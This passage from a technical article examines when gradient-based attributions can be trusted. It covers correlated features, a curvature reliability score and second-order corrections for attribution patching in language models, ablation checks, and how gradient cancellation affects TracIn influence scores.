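Later results support this caution. When *Playing the Network Backward* randomised all the weights of an image transformer, the maps from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. A tuned version of the paper's own method placed 71% of its attribution inside the labelled object, compared with 64% for the best existing method, but it was worse than the best existing methods at finding pixels whose removal changes the prediction.

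Good accuracy does not guarantee alignment either. Bordt and colleagues found that alignment fell during standard training as networks fitted the labels more closely, while training on adversarially altered images improved alignment. They measured gradients with respect to pixels, whereas *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* concerns alignment with a network's internal activations, so the two papers do not necessarily conflict.

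### Moving correlated features together

A simpler check needs only the correlations between features. In examples where feature j is higher by 1, a linear fit predicts that feature i is higher by cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)/var(xⱼ), the covariance of the two features divided by the variance of feature j. The rate at which the output changes along this direction is

Σᵢ gᵢ · cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) / var(xⱼ),

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i. Once the gradient is available, this takes almost no computation. To test a larger change, a researcher can move the features along the same direction and rerun the model, which takes one extra run per direction.

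Suppose the two sensors each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9 rather than 1. When a is higher by 1, b is higher by 0.9 on average, so f is higher by 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. When b is higher by 1, a is higher by 0.9 on average, so f is higher by 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. The score for b therefore changes from −4 when b moves alone to +0.5 when a moves with it.

These figures describe associations in the data and do not predict the result of adjusting one sensor by hand. Covariances can also miss curved relations such as x₂ = |x₁|. Replacing both features with their values from another real example preserves such relations. Each replacement requires one model run and gives the effect of one particular change, not an average.

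### Curvature and the reliability score

Derivatives describe small changes, but replacing a component's activation is often a large one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show how to estimate the error of attribution patching without running the intervention. Let M be the output measure, a the component's activation and δ the change in that activation. The true effect is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as Δ̂ = ∇M · δ. The error is

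Δ − Δ̂ = ½δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H, the *Hessian*, is the table of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The first term reflects how the slope changes along δ. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ. Dividing the first term by the estimate gives the reliability score:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. Attribution patching should be accurate when the score is near 0, but when it is near 1, curvature could cancel the whole estimate or double it.

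For M = a², a step from 1 to 2 has an estimated effect of 2 and a true effect of 3. The curvature term is 1, so the score R̃ is 0.5. A step from 0.1 to 1.1 has an estimated effect of 0.2 and a true effect of 1.2. The curvature term is still 1, but R̃ is now 5. The score rose tenfold because the estimate shrank, although the error stayed the same. For a step starting at a = 0, the estimate is 0, so the score is undefined.

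Cancellation can have the same effect, because Δ̂ is a signed sum. A component with an estimate of 0.01 and a curvature term of 0.02 has a score of 2. Another with an estimate of 5 and a curvature term of 1 has a score of only 0.2, although its error is about 50 times larger. When the estimate is near 0, Zhang and Wang recommend looking at a bound on the absolute error instead:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ½|δᵀHδ| + L‖δ‖³/6.

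Here L is an upper limit on how fast the Hessian changes along the step. Researchers have to estimate L, so the bound on the remainder is not guaranteed. With Zhang and Wang's estimates, it held for 82% of the cases they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

The score also relies on the network being smooth. In the ReLU network that computes a minimum, the gradient and the Hessian with respect to the larger input are both 0, so the score does not show that a large drop in that input would change the output.

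### Correcting for curvature

Adding the curvature term ½δᵀHδ to the estimate Δ̂ gives a second-order correction. Software can calculate this term without building the full Hessian, by differentiating ∇M · δ once more. This takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at each step. The computation grows in proportion to K, but the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of K².

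The correction needs the curvature of the whole network. In three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using only the neuron's curvature produced errors of over 750%.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Each cell gives the error of attribution patching, then the error after a one-step correction, then after a five-step correction. The tasks are to identify the recipient of a gift, complete a range of years with a later year, and recall a fact.

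| Model | Gift recipient | Later year | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 → 12.0 → 3.0 | 44.1 → 33.8 → 23.3 | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 47.5 → 18.0 | 35.7 → 25.6 → 21.5 | 68.7 → 65.6 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 → 5.7 → 2.9 | not reported | 41.6 → 35.8 → 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 → 9.1 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 0.6 → not reported | 51.7 → 43.2 → 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 8.4 → 3.5 | 19.5 → 7.8 → 6.5 | 53.2 → 50.5 → 48.7 |
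| Gemma-2-9B | not reported | not reported | 60.8 → 57.0 → 56.9 |

The correction works well for identifying gift recipients but leaves most of the error in factual recall. With Pythia-410M, the error on the gift task more than doubled after one step because the change in activation was too large for a second-order estimate. Using five steps fixed this. Zhang and Wang say that one step reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%, but in these results the reduction ranges from about 4% to 92%, excluding the Pythia-410M case where the error rose.

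The five-step correction is about as accurate as integrated gradients with the same amount of computation. On nine tasks with smaller models, it did better on two and tied on seven. For models with 8 billion or more parameters, the one-step version took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days.

The reliability score produces many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score was much more accurate once Zhang and Wang set aside the quarter of components with the smallest true effects. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its score of 1.32 flagged the problem, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

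### Comparing with ablation

Ablation tests the score against the model's behavior by replacing a component and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers usually compare the absolute score with |f(x) − f(x̃)|, where x̃ is the input or internal state after the replacement. Each component takes one extra run per example, so a researcher with 1,000 components could test only 100: the 25 with the highest gross totals, the 25 with the lowest net-to-gross ratios, the 25 with the highest reliability scores and 25 chosen at random. Testing only the highest-scoring components would not reveal important ones that the score missed.

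When ablating a component, it is often better to replace its activation with a value from another example than with 0, which may never occur in normal use. Ablation can still miss a mechanism if other components compensate, so a researcher may need to remove several components at once. It can also miss a mechanism if it removes opposing paths together, so the researcher may need to remove positive and negative paths separately. Testing every pair of 1,000 components would take 499,500 runs per example, but a low net-to-gross ratio can help the researcher choose which groups to test.

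### Does strong cancellation disqualify a score?

Research on training data offers a test of whether to discard gradients that mostly cancel. TracIn, a common method, estimates how much a training example influenced a prediction. At several stages of training, it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient, then adds the results.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* advises against using weights with strong cancellation. These weights hardly move during training but add large terms to every example's influence score, which makes it harder to tell important examples from unimportant ones.

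Yeh and colleagues tested this on a small network that sorts news stories into topics. Its 102 bias parameters, which are constants added to each unit's input, had a cancellation ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the other weights. They removed the training examples with the highest influence scores, retrained the network and measured the change in its prediction for the correct class. Without the biases in the score, removing supportive examples lowered the prediction by 0.065 instead of 0.036. Removing opposing examples raised it by 0.046 instead of 0.011. The results also differed between layers:

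| Layer used for the score | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing supportive examples | Change after removing opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

The two layers with less cancellation gave clearly better scores. But the comparison covers only four layers of one network, and those layers differ in other ways. The first layer, for example, has separate weights for each word, so it can pick out training examples that share words with the test example. Yeh and colleagues also warn that their finding may not apply when only the last layer is fine-tuned or when a model generates text.

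*First is Not Really Better Than Last* proves that including weights with strong cancellation can improve the estimate. Suppose a mislabelled example has gradients of 1 and 10 for two weights, and a correct example has gradients of 0.8 and −10, so the gradients for the second weight cancel exactly. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 for both weights, the first weight alone gives influences of 1 and 0.8, which differ by only 0.2. Using both weights gives 11 and −9.2, which makes the two training examples easy to tell apart.

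The second weight stays unchanged only because both examples are present. If we remove one, the other moves the weight, so the weight's large gradient matters for predicting what would happen without that example. However, the theorem shows only that some validation example benefits. If the validation example's gradient for the second weight is −0.01 instead of 1, the two influences are equal at 0.9.

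Vitel and Chhabra, who wrote the paper, also tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added incorrect labels to standard language tasks, removed the 30% of training examples that looked most harmful, and retrained. A layer's cancellation correlated only weakly with the resulting accuracy, between −0.3 and 0.3. The word-embedding layer had the least cancellation in each of the three models where they report it, but early or middle attention layers usually gave better results in the larger models. On Llama-3.2 1B, no influence method beat removing examples at random.

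In Mistral 7B, the final classification layer had the most cancellation on average and generally gave poor results, as Yeh and colleagues would predict. But the results depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. When they let each validation example vote for the training examples that looked most harmful, instead of averaging influences, TracIn on that layer rose from 12th place to a tie for first. The gradients cancelled just as much with voting, so cancellation alone cannot explain the poor results with averaging.

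Yeh and colleagues try to change individual predictions, while Vitel and Chhabra try to clean a whole dataset. Together, their results suggest that strong cancellation is a reason to test a score but not to discard it. Vitel and Chhabra found that the share of known incorrect labels a method catches is a better guide to final accuracy. The correlation was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 when they averaged influences, and reached 0.9 with voting. This check requires knowing which labels are wrong, so researchers usually have to add the errors themselves.

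### When gradient magnitudes deserve trust

Gradient magnitudes are most trustworthy when the inputs vary independently, the contributions mostly have the same sign, the changes of interest are small, curvature is low, and interventions on a sample of components match the scores. For example, if 95% of the gross total has one sign, the net-to-gross ratio is 0.9, and gross sensitivity overstates the net effect by only 11%. If the reliability score is 0.1, the main curvature error is a tenth of the estimate.

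Some questions don't require all of these conditions. An engineer who wants to know what happens when one sensor fails can ignore the correlation between sensors, because only one reading changes. A researcher looking for opposing mechanisms expects contributions of both signs. Agreement with interventions is the hardest condition to omit, because it is the only one that compares the score with what the model does.
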